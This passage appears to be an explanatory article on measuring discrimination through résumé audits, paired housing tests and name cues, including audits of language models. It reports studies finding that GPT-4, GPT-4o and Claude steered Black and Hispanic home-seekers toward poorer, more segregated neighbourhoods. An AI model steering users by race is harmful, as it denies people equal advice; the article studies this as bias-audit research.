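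*Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?* (2019), also by Quillian and colleagues, extended the comparison to 97 experiments in nine countries in Europe and North America. IPR, the Northwestern University research institute where Quillian works, reports that the team found discrimination against nonwhite applicants in all nine, at levels that varied by country. Quillian said these were the only countries with at least three suitable experiments, so the study does not show what happens elsewhere.

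A later analysis by Quillian and John Lee covered 90 studies and 174,000 applications in six countries, from a British experiment in 1969 to an American one in 2019. According to Northwestern Now's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023), they found no average change in hiring discrimination over time across the six countries. Discrimination could still have risen in one country and fallen in another.

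Differences in base rates also make trends in ratios hard to interpret. Kline and colleagues compare their gap of 2.1 percentage points with gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points in two other recent American audits. As a share of the Black callback rate, the three gaps are 9, 23 and 17 per cent respectively. The 9 per cent ratio comes from the newest study, Kline and colleagues' own, but it is weak evidence that discrimination has fallen because the gaps in points are so similar. They also suggest that very large employers may discriminate less than the smaller ones in most earlier audits.

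### What the callback gap estimates

A callback gap estimates the average effect of a cue on one decision across the jobs that researchers sampled. The same average can come from slight bias at every job or severe bias at a few. Kline and colleagues could establish that applicants with Black names faced discrimination at 7 per cent or more of the jobs in their study, but eight applications per job were too few to show which jobs those were. The average can also mislead if employers are less certain about one group's unlisted qualities than the other's, as a later section explains.

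Bertrand and Mullainathan signaled race with distinctive names, which many Black Americans don't have. They acknowledge that their results may not represent those people, and that some employers may not have noticed the names. An employer who calls both applicants back may also still prefer one when making an offer or setting pay (see the section on deployed systems).

Researchers can sample only jobs that are practical to audit. Bertrand and Mullainathan used newspaper advertisements that accepted written applications, and Kline and colleagues used entry-level jobs on websites that their methods could handle. Neither study covers jobs that people find through friends and relatives. The gap across all hiring could be larger or smaller than the one in the audits if Black and white workers rely on such contacts to different degrees, or if employers who hire that way discriminate differently.

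## What does paired testing in housing add?

A résumé audit usually records one event, the employer's first reply. In a paired housing test, two people approach the same landlord or estate agent and write down everything they learn and see, so researchers can compare how much help each got. Scholars and community groups ran the first such tests in the United States in the 1950s. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has sponsored national studies of this kind about once a decade since the late 1970s.

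### Running a paired test

Oh and Yinger (2015) explain in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* that managers of paired tests first recruit testers who can pass for ordinary home-seekers. The managers then train the testers, draw a random sample of advertised homes and build one test around each home. They give both testers an invented income and household that qualify them for that home, so a tester's assigned income may be far higher in one test than in the next. In HUD's national studies, the minority tester always had a slightly higher assigned income than the white partner, so agents had no financial reason to prefer the white tester.

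The testers contact the agent separately, a short time apart. Most studies randomise who goes first, because a flat may be let to someone else between the two visits. Each tester asks about the advertised home and anything similar, tries to see as many homes as possible and mentions no other preferences. The testers have no contact with each other during the test. Each fills in a report form alone, and a manager usually goes through it with them afterwards.

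In HUD's study *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013) divided the search into three steps. Testers first tried to make an appointment by phone or email. At the appointment, they asked which homes were available and then asked to see them.

The researchers also checked whether agents were likely to recognise a tester's race. Three people judged each tester's race from their name and a recording of their speech, and three others also saw a photograph. Agents treated minority testers worse when the judges could readily identify the tester's race than when the judges took the tester for white.

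### Fewer refusals, but fewer homes

HUD's first national study, in 1977, covered only discrimination against Black home-seekers. Agents often told Black testers that an advertised home was unavailable even though it was available to their white partners. By 1989 this had become much less common, but the difference in the number of flats that agents showed to Black and white renters had grown. Turner and colleagues suggest that agents who would once have turned Black renters away were now letting them in but showing them fewer flats. That difference has since shrunk, although the studies can be compared only roughly because the housing market and HUD's methods have changed.

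The 2012 study consisted of more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Pitingolo and Ross (2015), in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*, give the results for white and Black renters at each step:

| Outcome | Both testers, or equal numbers | White tester favoured | Black tester favoured | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got an appointment | 94.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4 |
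| Heard of at least one available home | 95.0% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.9 |
| Heard of more homes than partner | 54.1% | 27.5% | 18.5% | 9.0 |
| Inspected more homes than partner | 69.1% | 16.9% | 14.1% | 2.8 |

The later rows include only tests in which both testers reached that stage. Researchers who recorded only appointments, or only whether anything was available, would have found almost no discrimination against Black renters. The clearest difference was in how many homes the agent mentioned.

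Over the whole search, Black renters learned of 11.4 per cent fewer homes than white renters and saw 4.2 per cent fewer. The differences were larger for Black buyers, who learned of 17.0 per cent fewer homes than white buyers and saw 17.7 per cent fewer. The figures for Asian buyers were similar. Hispanic renters also learned of and saw fewer homes, but Turner and colleagues found no significant overall difference for Hispanic buyers.

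Home-seekers would struggle to detect unequal treatment on their own. In one test, an agent showed a white tester the two-bedroom flat they had asked about, plus a one-bedroom flat, and explained how to apply for both. The tester's Hispanic partner arrived at the same office two hours later and was told nothing was available.

### Gross and net adverse treatment

Both flats could have been taken in those two hours, so even this test does not prove discrimination. Researchers summarise the results of many tests with two measures. Gross adverse treatment is the share of tests in which the white tester does better. Net adverse treatment is that share minus the share in which the minority tester does better. If agents favour the white tester in 20 per cent of tests and the Black tester in 15 per cent, the gross figure is 20 per cent and the net figure is 5 percentage points. The callback gap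 in a résumé audit is also a net figure.

The disagreement is over how to interpret the 15 per cent. Suppose that chance favours each tester in *r* per cent of tests, that agents systematically favour the white tester in *w* per cent, and that they systematically favour the Black tester in *b* per cent. Then

gross = *w* + *r*

net = (*w* + *r*) − (*b* + *r*) = *w* − *b*.

The gross figure therefore overstates systematic discrimination against Black testers by the amount due to chance, while the net figure understates it by the amount of systematic favouring of Black testers. If agents never systematically favour Black testers, all of the 15 per cent is due to chance and the rate of systematic discrimination against them is 5 per cent. But if chance accounts for only 5 per cent in each direction, agents systematically favour the white tester in 15 per cent of tests and the Black tester in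 10 per cent. Both cases produce the same observed rates of 20 and 15 per cent. The second could arise if agents reserve some homes for white customers and others for Black customers.

To separate discrimination from chance, researchers can send three testers, two of them of the same race. Any difference in how those two are treated is due to chance. HUD tried this at two sites in 2002 and found no sign that the net figure understated discrimination. Pitingolo and Ross call the wider evidence mixed but lean toward the net figure. In sales tests, the gross figure is often 30 to 40 points higher than the net one, and agents sort customers by neighbourhood far too rarely to explain the gap. Turner and colleagues also emphasise net figures, as a conservative lower bound. Two sites provide little evidence, but three-person tests are expensive. An auditor of a language model can get the equivalent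 of a same-race pair by running the same prompt twice, which measures the noise floor.

### Steering

An agent can also show both testers the same number of homes but in different places. US fair housing law bans steering customers toward or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. One agent in the 2012 study told a white tester "I'm not prejudiced" and then advised against South Albuquerque because it had "too many Hispanics".

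Averages, like net figures, can hide steering. In some of the 2012 sales tests, agents showed the white tester neighbourhoods where the share of white residents was about 17 percentage points higher than in those they showed the Black or Asian tester. In others, they showed the minority tester neighbourhoods that were 14 to 15 points whiter. These differences largely cancelled out, and across all tests the neighbourhoods that agents recommended to white testers were on average less than 2 points whiter.

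Two neighbourhoods with the same racial mix can differ in school quality or crime. Christensen and Timmins (2022), in *Sorting or Steering*, combined HUD's test results with detailed neighbourhood data for the 28 areas. They found that agents steered minority testers toward places with weaker schools, more assaults and more pollution. They also estimate that steering alone could account for a disproportionate number of the minority households in high-poverty neighbourhoods, even if minority and white households had the same incomes and wanted the same locations. This estimate depends on a model of how families choose where to live, since testers never move in. The article prompted a formal comment, *The Many Misspellings of Albuquerque*, and a response from Christensen and Timmins, so its estimates shouldn't be treated as settled.

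### What testers know and how well they match

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that unmatched differences between testers could seriously bias the results, in an unknown direction. A manager can assign testers an income but can't randomly assign their race, so the white testers as a group might be more talkative or better dressed. John Yinger replied that such differences were unlikely to matter much. Oh and Yinger point out that housing transactions are relatively simple and that agents usually ask customers about few traits, so an invented profile covers most of what an agent wants to know.

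In HUD's 2000 study, researchers recorded the testers' real incomes, education and other traits, and adjusting for these barely changed the results. Traits they didn't record, such as charm, could still have biased the results.

Testers who know the purpose of a study may look for discrimination or provoke it, so some studies tell them only that they are helping with research on how agents market homes. In 1989 and 2000 HUD told testers the real purpose. It wanted to train testers of different races together, and they might have guessed the purpose from seeing each other. HUD also needed to prepare some testers for what might happen, so that they wouldn't overreact and spoil a test. In 1989 one agent reacted visibly when a Black tester got out of the car, then jumped into his or her own car and drove away. Many testers came back from such visits angry.

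Testers' expectations probably affect some outcomes more than others. A tester who expects rudeness may hear it in a neutral remark, but is less likely to miscount the flats an agent showed. Expectations could still change how hard a tester pushes to see more flats.

Other limits probably make the HUD figures too low. The testers were clearly well qualified, and some research suggests that agents discriminate more against people with weaker finances. The tests also end before anyone applies for a lease or a mortgage. Some landlords have learned to watch for testers, and Freiberg and Squires (2015) report in *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing* that many violators in the New York region have changed their practices to avoid detection.

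### Asking a model where to live

A language model seldom refuses to suggest a neighbourhood, so auditors have to compare what it suggests to different home-seekers. Liu, So and colleagues ran the first large audit of this kind in *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024). They sent GPT-4 168,000 prompts about renting and buying in ten large American cities, varying the home-seeker's race, sexuality, family status and source of income, among other traits. GPT-4 steered people by race and directed minority home-seekers toward neighbourhoods with fewer opportunities. When a prompt gave no race, GPT-4's suggestions most resembled those for white people. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

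Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, tested seven later models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are also old by now. Each model played an estate agent and suggested five zip codes (US postal areas) in New York, Chicago, Houston or Los Angeles for a buyer from out of state. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, white or of no stated race. The first version of the prompt gave only these details. The second added one of four sets of preferences, such as good schools and parks for a family. The third also asked the model to infer the buyer's priorities before answering.

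For each combination of model, city and buyer, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between how often the model suggested a zip code and the share of its residents who were of the buyer's race. A correlation near 1 means that the model more often suggested zip codes where that share was higher, and a negative one means that it more often suggested those where the share was lower. Each cell below counts the statistically significant correlations out of a maximum of 28 (seven models in four cities).

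| Buyer | Race only | With wishes | With wishes and inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 toward own group, 0 away | 6 toward, 2 away | 5 toward, 0 away |
| Hispanic | 5 toward, 1 away | 1 toward, 5 away | 1 toward, 4 away |
| White | 6 toward, 0 away | 10 toward, 1 away | 10 toward, 0 away |

Chance would produce one or two significant results per cell, so most of these counts are too high to be due to chance. They are still a minority of the 28, and the models involved changed from city to city. Samad and colleagues conclude that extra context often increases steering, because a model interprets the same wish differently for different buyers. The table supports this only for white buyers. The prompts with wishes also had four times as many runs, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

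A correlation for one group also can't show steering on its own, because it doesn't compare matched buyers. If a model suggests the same mostly white zip codes to everyone, the correlation for white buyers is high even though the model steers nobody. Something like this seems to have happened in Houston, where models that inferred priorities suggested whiter areas to Black and Hispanic buyers too.

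The Chicago results are more convincing because they compare buyers with the same wishes. For families who wanted a quiet area, good schools and a sense of safety, GPT-4o and Claude recommended majority-Black zip codes on the South Side to Black buyers. Many of those zip codes had low incomes and high poverty. For the other buyers, the models mainly recommended the North Side, where conditions were generally better. A white buyer and a Black buyer would each have received five plausible suggestions, with no sign that the other's were different.

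Measuring only the tone of an answer could also miss this, because a positive description can still leave out the school or the train station. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025), the advocacy group where Samad and colleagues work, had models write property descriptions for 800 homes in areas with different racial majorities. The descriptions were highly positive throughout, and their measured sentiment hardly changed.

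### Choosing from a fixed list

*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) gave newer models less freedom. Lo wrote requests from 150 imaginary New York renters, each with a budget, a number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, a model had to pick five homes from a fixed list of 120 real listings, 40 of which met all the renter's limits. The cheaper of two OpenAI models did this for all 150 renters, while the more expensive one and Claude Opus 5 did it for the same 60 of them. The request came with no name, a white-sounding name, a Black-sounding name or a statement that the renter had a housing voucher.

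Of 48 comparisons between a request with one of these cues and the plain request, 47 showed no significant difference. In the exception, Claude chose homes about $28 a month cheaper for voucher holders, which may simply be good advice. No model refused to help anyone. Lo also compared the neighbourhoods of the recommended homes on measures including income, rent and racial mix, and found no significant differences across 105 comparisons.

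Lo warns that the study could have missed rent differences of less than about $350 a month, but the reported significance tests suggest it was much more precise. For the cheaper OpenAI model, the Black-sounding names raised the rent measure by $7.82 compared with no name (p = 0.53), which implies a margin of error of roughly $25 either way. The white-sounding names raised it by $5.32, so the two sets of names differed by $2.50.

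These results are compatible with the earlier audits. Lo's models could not choose where to look, and Lo suggests that steering may happen at that stage. Other differences between the designs could also explain the results. Samad and colleagues stated the buyer's race outright and used older models, while Lo signalled race with names and used listings mostly from expensive areas, which left less room for steering. To find out which difference matters, a researcher would have to test the same models with the same renters, both with and without a fixed list.

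In Lo's tests, equal treatment did not ensure good recommendations. The models almost always respected the renters' limits, but for 39 per cent of the cheaper OpenAI model's recommendations, the same list included another home that cost less, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. The better home was typically $900 a month cheaper. The 39 per cent figure depends heavily on the length and make-up of the list, and ranged from 18 to 51 per cent when Lo varied them. The model overlooked better homes for all groups, so an auditor who checked only whether it answered, or only whether it treated the groups alike, would have missed the problem.

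## What does a name signal besides race and gender?

The names that auditors use to signal race can also suggest social class, age, religion or birthplace, and some employers may be wary of any unfamiliar name. An employer who calls Greg but not Jamal could be reacting to any of these. Researchers call such an unwanted difference a confound because it could produce the same result as the trait being tested.

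A name may also signal age. In *How to Study Discrimination (or Anything) With Names; If You Must*, Simonsohn (2015) gives the example of Jennifer, the most popular name for American baby girls from 1970 to 1984, and John, which has been common for 120 years. A reader may therefore picture a woman of a particular generation and a man of no particular age. Researchers who had compared a Jennifer with a John replied that both applicants had just left college, so readers would have assumed they were the same age.

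Birth records are a poor guide to the age a name suggests. Johfre asked people about 228 American first names and found that most strongly suggest an age, but often not the true average age of the people who have them. People were also much more likely to associate older-sounding names with white people than with Black people, so an audit that uses names to signal race can accidentally measure the effects of age too.

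### Do people recognise the intended race?

An audit can detect racial discrimination only if employers notice the racial cue. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 correspondence studies that had used names to signal race, and fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names. Gaddis then ran an online survey in which 7,881 people wrote down the race or ethnicity they associated with a series of names. The first names came from New York birth records, which list the mother's race and education.

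Without a surname, people read the Black first names as Black 75 per cent of the time on average. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent with a typically Black surname, such as Washington, and fell to 66.5 per cent with a typically white one. The differences between individual first names were much larger. With a Black surname, over 95 per cent of people read DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal as Black, but fewer than 65 per cent read Bria and Jasmine that way.

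Much of this variation went with the education of the mothers who chose the names. About 92 per cent of New York children named DaQuan have Black mothers, and the same is true of Jabari. But only 13 per cent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 57 per cent of those who chose Jabari. People recognised names like DaQuan far more often:

| Education of mothers who chose the name | Black names read as Black | White names read as white |
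|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

(These figures include first names with mismatched surnames, which lowers them, especially for white names.)

Auditors therefore face a trade-off. The Black names that signal race most clearly tend to come from less educated families, while names from more educated families are a weaker signal. A weak signal shrinks the measured gap. If employers respond only to the race they perceive, then

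measured gap = true gap × (share who read the Black names as Black − share who read the white names as Black).

Suppose the true gap is 10 points and nobody mistakes a white name for a Black one. Black names that 92 per cent of employers recognise as Black would produce a gap of about 9 points, and those that 60 per cent recognise would produce a gap of 6. An auditor who switched to names like Jabari and found a smaller gap could not tell whether employers had been reacting to class or had just not recognised the new names as Black.

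### Did the best-known audit measure class?

In *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names* (2003), the economists Fryer and Levitt found that a name had also become a strong signal of socioeconomic status among Black Americans born in the previous two decades. The Marginal Revolution post *If Shemekia were Sally would she earn more?* (2003) quotes their finding that over 40 per cent of Black girls born in California in recent years had a name that none of the roughly 100,000 white girls born there in the same year had received.

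Fryer and Levitt (2004) also found that people with distinctively Black names did no worse in later life than others with similar circumstances at birth. Their working paper reported no negative causal impact, while the journal version more cautiously reports no negative relationship. This finding seems to conflict with the résumé audits, but Fryer and Levitt argue that the two are compatible. One possibility is that an employer who discriminates will learn an applicant's race at the interview anyway, so a less distinctive name would only delay the rejection.

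If distinctively Black names suggest low status, employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit may have been avoiding poorer applicants rather than Black ones, a possibility the two researchers considered themselves. In Massachusetts birth records, about 92 per cent of mothers who chose the study's white names had finished high school, compared with 61 per cent for the Black women's names and 67 per cent for the Black men's.

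To test the class explanation, they compared names within each combination of race and sex. If employers cared about class, names from more educated families should have received more callbacks. In all four groups, those names tended to receive slightly fewer. Among the nine Black women's names, Aisha had the most educated mothers and the lowest callback rate, 2.2 per cent, while Latonya had the least educated mothers and the second-highest rate, 9.1 per cent. If the names had mainly signalled a poor background, a better address should also have helped Black applicants more than white ones, but it didn't.

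Simonsohn replies that these tests used very noisy measures of class and small samples. None of the four correlations was statistically significant, and each man's name appeared on only about 70 résumés, enough for around five callbacks. Kline and colleagues provide better evidence from a much larger audit, which used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex and about 1,100 applications per name. They found no more variation between names within a group than chance would produce. That makes a large class effect unlikely, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed, because chance alone would typically move a name's contact rate by about 1.3 percentage points.

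### Audits with higher-status names

Other researchers avoided names with strong class associations. Darolia, Koedel and colleagues (2016), in *Race and gender effects on employer interest in job applicants*, sent nearly 9,000 résumés to employers in seven American cities and found little evidence that employers preferred any racial group. This could mean that the gap disappears when names don't suggest low status. But employers may not have noticed the race signal, which came mainly from surnames such as Washington and Jefferson, combined with first names that are not distinctively Black.

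In Gaddis's survey, people still read white first names as white 68 per cent of the time when they came with a Black surname. If about a third of employers noticed the surname, a true gap of 3 points would appear as 1 point, which an audit of this size could easily miss. Washington and Jefferson are more distinctive than most of the Black surnames Gaddis tested, so more than a third of employers may have noticed them. *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* (Crabtree and Chykina, 2018) points out that the chance that a person with a given surname is Black varies with the local population, so what a surname suggests also depends on where the reader lives.

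Simonsohn (2016) discusses a similar case in *Greg vs. Jamal*. Deming and colleagues sent out 10,484 résumés and got the same overall callback rate as Bertrand and Mullainathan, 8.2 per cent, but the rate for white applicants was 0.4 percentage points lower than for the others. The Black names in Deming's study included Malik, Darius and Andre. When Simonsohn asked 202 people to compare names from the two studies, they tended to associate Deming's with higher status. In another survey, people read Deming's names as somewhat less Black than Bertrand and Mullainathan's, but still far more Black than a set of control names.

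Simonsohn tentatively concludes that class explains both the original gap and its absence here. But Deming and colleagues' software also did not record which of the other applicants had Black names and which had Hispanic names. Employers might have rejected Black applicants and favoured Hispanic ones, and the two effects would have cancelled out. So neither this study nor the one by Darolia and colleagues shows that employers ignore race when class is equal.

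### Is class part of the effect of race?

When Simonsohn raised the problem that names signal class as well as race, Mullainathan replied that it wasn't clear researchers should remove class differences, since race and class are correlated in real life. The combined effect of everything a name suggests is the right figure for someone called Lakisha who wants to know her chances of an interview, but a researcher who wants to know why employers passed her over needs to separate the causes.

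Separating race from class is difficult in principle as well as in practice. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) surveyed 11,530 people for *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* and found that Americans associate Black and Hispanic names with less education, lower income and a lower social class. An employer may assume an applicant is poor because they think the applicant is Black. Holding perceived class constant would then remove part of the racial discrimination the researcher set out to measure. Crabtree and colleagues call the class signal a "feature" or a "bug", depending on the research question, and recommend that researchers decide which effect they want to measure before choosing names.

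Respondents in one of the surveys also learned the person's education. Those told that someone had a high school diploma or a state university degree still placed people with Black names in a lower social class. An Ivy League degree narrowed the difference considerably but did not eliminate it. Employers might think about class less than these respondents, who were asked about it.

A class signal biases an audit only if the people being tested respond to it. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, checked this using an earlier audit in which researchers emailed state legislators under many different names. They used public records to measure what else each name was associated with, and found no sign that a name's status affected the legislators' replies. But legislators answering constituents may care less about class than employers do.

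### Lists of tested names

Researchers can now choose names using published ratings. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) rates 1,000 first names and 21 surnames on perceived race, and 336 of the first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings vary widely even among names of the same race and gender, so two audits that use different "Black names" may be testing quite different impressions. Names can also suggest education, income and citizenship, so *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides another set of tested names.

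With such a list, a researcher can pick Black and white names that people rate as similar in class. But a language model may associate different things with the same names than people do.

### Four ways to tell a model someone's race

Auditors of models can also use cues that would be impractical on a résumé. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues for the same race lead to the same conclusions. They ran 14.8 million prompts on two small open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, and on GPT-5.2. In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on race or gender.

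The researchers signalled race in four ways:

- For names, they added a note such as "User name is Tyrone", using three separate lists of 200 first names.
- For dialect, they used GPT-5 nano to translate the request into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and a native speaker checked the results.
- For conversation history, they inserted earlier chats that real Black or white users had had with a model.
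- For explicit labels, they added a note such as "User is a Black male".

For each prompt, they calculated how far a cue shifted the model's answer:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without any cue.

This produced a list of thousands of shifts for each cue, one per prompt. They then correlated the lists for pairs of cues. A correlation near 1 means two cues raised and lowered the answers to the same prompts.

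| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, conversation histories from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, conversation history and other cue types | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cue types | 0.49 |
| Black and white versions of the same cue | 0.98 |

Adding a name changes a model's answers in nearly the same way whichever race the name suggests. The shifts for Black names and for white names correlate at about 0.99. The 0.99 agreement between lists in the first row is therefore little evidence of how the model responds to race, and it doesn't show that all lists signal race equally well.

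The method of calculation probably also raises some of these correlations. Every shift subtracts the same answer to the plain prompt, so a chance fluctuation in that answer moves all the shifts for the prompt together. Each answer with Black names is an average over about 100 names, which removes most of the chance variation on that side. Even if names had no effect at all, the shifts from two name lists would therefore correlate at nearly 1. The dialect prompt has only one version, so its answer varies by chance about as much as the plain one. If *s*² is that variance and neither cue has any effect, the correlation between dialect and names would be

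*s*² / √(2*s*² × *s*²) = 0.71.

The reported 0.49 is lower, so dialect probably changes answers in its own way, but comparing 0.99 with 0.49 makes the difference between the cues look larger than it is.

### When the gap changes direction

The comparisons between Black and white users don't have this problem. For each cue, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users, so that 1 means equal treatment, and repeated this for all nine combinations of three models and three topics. In eight of the nine, results favoured Black users with at least one cue and white users with another, and the margins of error did not overlap. About a third of the time, a test with a single cue gave a different direction from the one most cues gave.

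Some of these reversals involve very small differences. Names and conversation histories mostly produced ratios close to 1, but with up to a million prompts for each cue and topic, even a tiny difference can exceed the margin of error. Dialect and explicit labels tended to produce larger differences. With OLMo2, for example, the dialect ratios were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 for the three topics.

Dialect comparisons also have a different baseline from name comparisons, which use a white name. The researchers had no distinctively white dialect to use, so they compared African American English with the plain prompt in standard English. Two of the models assumed that the writer of the plain prompt was white, but GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown" when asked.

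### Does the model notice the cue?

Tonneau and colleagues suggest that cues lead to different results because some signal race more strongly than others and some change other features of the prompt. To measure the strength of the signal, they asked each model to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. With explicit labels, LLaMA and GPT-5.2 identified more than 99 per cent of the Black users. With names, LLaMA identified between 5 and 11 per cent and GPT-5.2 between 9 and 36 per cent, depending on the list of names. With dialect, the figures were 14.5 per cent for LLaMA and 9.7 per cent for GPT-5.2, and with conversation history they were below 2 per cent for both. The small gaps found with names may therefore mean only that the models had not identified the user's race.

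To look for the influence of other features, the researchers measured each prompt's reading level from the length of its sentences and words. Dialect lowered the reading level, and conversation histories raised it. They then estimated how well reading level, the race they had signalled and the race the model inferred each predicted its answers. Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine combinations of model and topic, and inferred race in seven. Inferred race was usually a stronger predictor than signalled race. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, inferred race was associated with a difference of about $1,240, compared with about $240 for signalled race. These are correlations, and much of the variation in answers remained unexplained.

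A cue can affect a model's advice even if the model doesn't identify the user's race. OLMo2 never classified a writer of African American English as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It may have been responding to the grammar or the informality, but either way, a Black user who writes in that dialect gets different advice.

### What models read into full names

Models identify race much more reliably from full names designed for audits. In *AgentFairBench*, a test of models' decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) showed 30 full names to four models and ten human volunteers. Every model and volunteer identified the intended race for every name. Many of the names came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, and each first name had a matching surname, as in Lakisha Washington. Tonneau and colleagues used only first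 names, drew them from longer lists and placed them in requests about something else. A model that can identify race from a name in isolation might not do so while answering a medical question.

Morla and colleagues also asked what else the names suggested. The volunteers gave Black names a lower social status in 56 per cent of their ratings and never did so for white names. Among the models, one rated 93 per cent of the Black names as lower status, while Qwen, an open model, rated none that way. Names that people consider equal in class may therefore differ in class for some models but not others.

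Hispanic names also suggested that a person was foreign-born. The volunteers classified the person this way in 95 per cent of ratings, the Llama model in 70 per cent and the Qwen model in 100 per cent. Both models did so for at most 10 per cent of the Black and white names. Morla and colleagues therefore do not interpret any result for Hispanic names as an effect of race alone.

The researchers also tested whether names that are hard to pronounce put applicants at a disadvantage. They had expected the white names to be the easiest, but volunteers found them slightly harder than the Black ones, and Geoffrey Schroeder was the hardest. Pronunciation could therefore have explained why white men's names received the lowest scores in several of the hiring tests. When the researchers removed everyone called Schroeder, the pattern kept its direction in three of the four affected tests and grew stronger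 in two, which is weak evidence against pronunciation as the cause. The researchers had recruited the volunteers themselves, so the ratings may not represent the public.

### Choosing better cues

The simplest remedy is to use many names for each group. Simonsohn suggests about 20, so that the peculiarities of any one name matter less. Using more names doesn't remove a difference shared across the whole group, such as lower perceived class. Researchers can try to match class by comparing Jamal with a low-status white name such as Billy Bob. But people may also associate that name with a region, and they recognise the race of lower-status white names less reliably.

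Auditors can also report the results for each name and check whether names with higher class ratings do better. Running the model more times makes the estimate for each name more precise, but an audit with nine names per group still has only nine data points per group for separating class from other associations.

An auditor can also vary class and race independently, for example by stating each applicant's education or family background, and then compare the racial gap at each level of class. Stated facts may not fully override what a name implies, as the Ivy League example suggests.

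Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing models with several cues and reporting the result for each cue and the range, instead of a single average. The cues should resemble the ways real users reveal who they are. Explicit labels isolate race best, but few people state their race when they ask for salary advice, and labels can make the purpose of a test obvious. Realistic cues such as dialect, however, change many things at once.

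Tonneau and colleagues also recommend measuring what the model infers from each cue before interpreting a gap, as Gaebler and colleagues did. But a model's answer to a direct question about someone's race may not reflect what influences its decisions. OLMo2 failed this check for dialect, yet dialect produced its largest gaps, so an auditor who had discarded dialect because of the check would have missed them.

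## What does a gap between matched cases prove?

Heckman and Siegelman, the economists who doubted that live testers could be properly matched, also made a deeper criticism in 1993. They argued that a callback gap can appear between perfectly matched written applications even if employers apply one standard to everyone and expect both groups to be equally good on average. If they are right, a gap doesn't prove that employers hold one group to a higher standard, even when the names on the applications signal only race.

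### Equal averages, unequal spread

A résumé shows only part of what an employer cares about, and the employer has to guess the rest, such as how reliable the applicant is. Suppose the employer believes that this unseen quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 in both groups A and B, but varies more in B, with a standard deviation of 1.5 compared with 1 in A.

The employer requires the résumé and the unseen quality to add up to a fixed standard. An applicant with a weak résumé therefore needs a higher unseen quality, say at least 1, than an applicant with a strong résumé, who needs only −1. The table shows the share of each group that would pass. In the last row, the employer does discriminate, by requiring 0.5 more from group B.

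| | Weak résumé | Strong résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16% | 84% |
| Group B, same standard | 25% | 75% |
| Group B, standard 0.5 higher | 16% | 63% |

An employer who doesn't know an applicant's unseen quality and judges by probability will prefer group B among weak résumés, because more of B's applicants are much better than their résumés show. Among strong résumés, the same employer will prefer group A, because more of B's applicants are also much worse than their résumés show. An auditor who sent weak résumés could therefore report discrimination against A, and one who sent strong résumés could report discrimination against B, although the employer's standard never changed. In the last row, the employer penalises group B, but an auditor who sent only weak résumés would find no gap.

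Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, plots the same pattern as a curve, using these two spreads. The direction of bias in a real audit depends on which group employers think varies more and on whether the résumés are weak or strong compared with those of real applicants, and researchers seldom know either.

Heckman also thought that the existing audits showed little discrimination. In paired job tests in Chicago and Denver, employers treated the white and Black testers alike about 86 per cent of the time. Heckman wrote that only "a zealot" could find pervasive discrimination in such data. But neither tester got the job in most of the tests counted as equal treatment. In Washington, employers hired only the white tester in 19.1 per cent of tests and only the Black tester in 5.8 per cent, a 13-point gap that is hard to call slight. The Denver results favoured Black testers, but ten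 of the twelve tests in which only the Black tester got the job involved the same two people, who may well have differed in more than race.

### Separating a penalty from a difference in spread

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, shows that an auditor can separate the two effects by sending résumés of varying quality. If an employer thinks unseen quality varies a lot in one group, a better résumé changes that group's chances less. The model behind this is

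P(callback) = Φ((*q* − *s* − *d*) / *σ*),

where *q* is the quality of the résumé, *s* is the employer's standard, *d* is any extra amount demanded from the group and *σ* is the spread of its unseen quality. Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a percentage.

The last row of the table shows how the correction works. On the bell curve, group A's rates of 16 and 84 per cent correspond to positions of −1 and 1, and group B's rates of 16 and 63 per cent correspond to −1 and 0.33. The better résumé moves A by 2 units and B by only 1.33, so B's spread must be 2 / 1.33 = 1.5 times A's. Multiplying B's positions by 1.5 puts them on A's scale, at −1.5 and 0.5. Both are 0.5 below A's positions, and that difference is the penalty. In the middle row, the same steps put B at −1 and 1, the same positions as A, so the penalty is zero.

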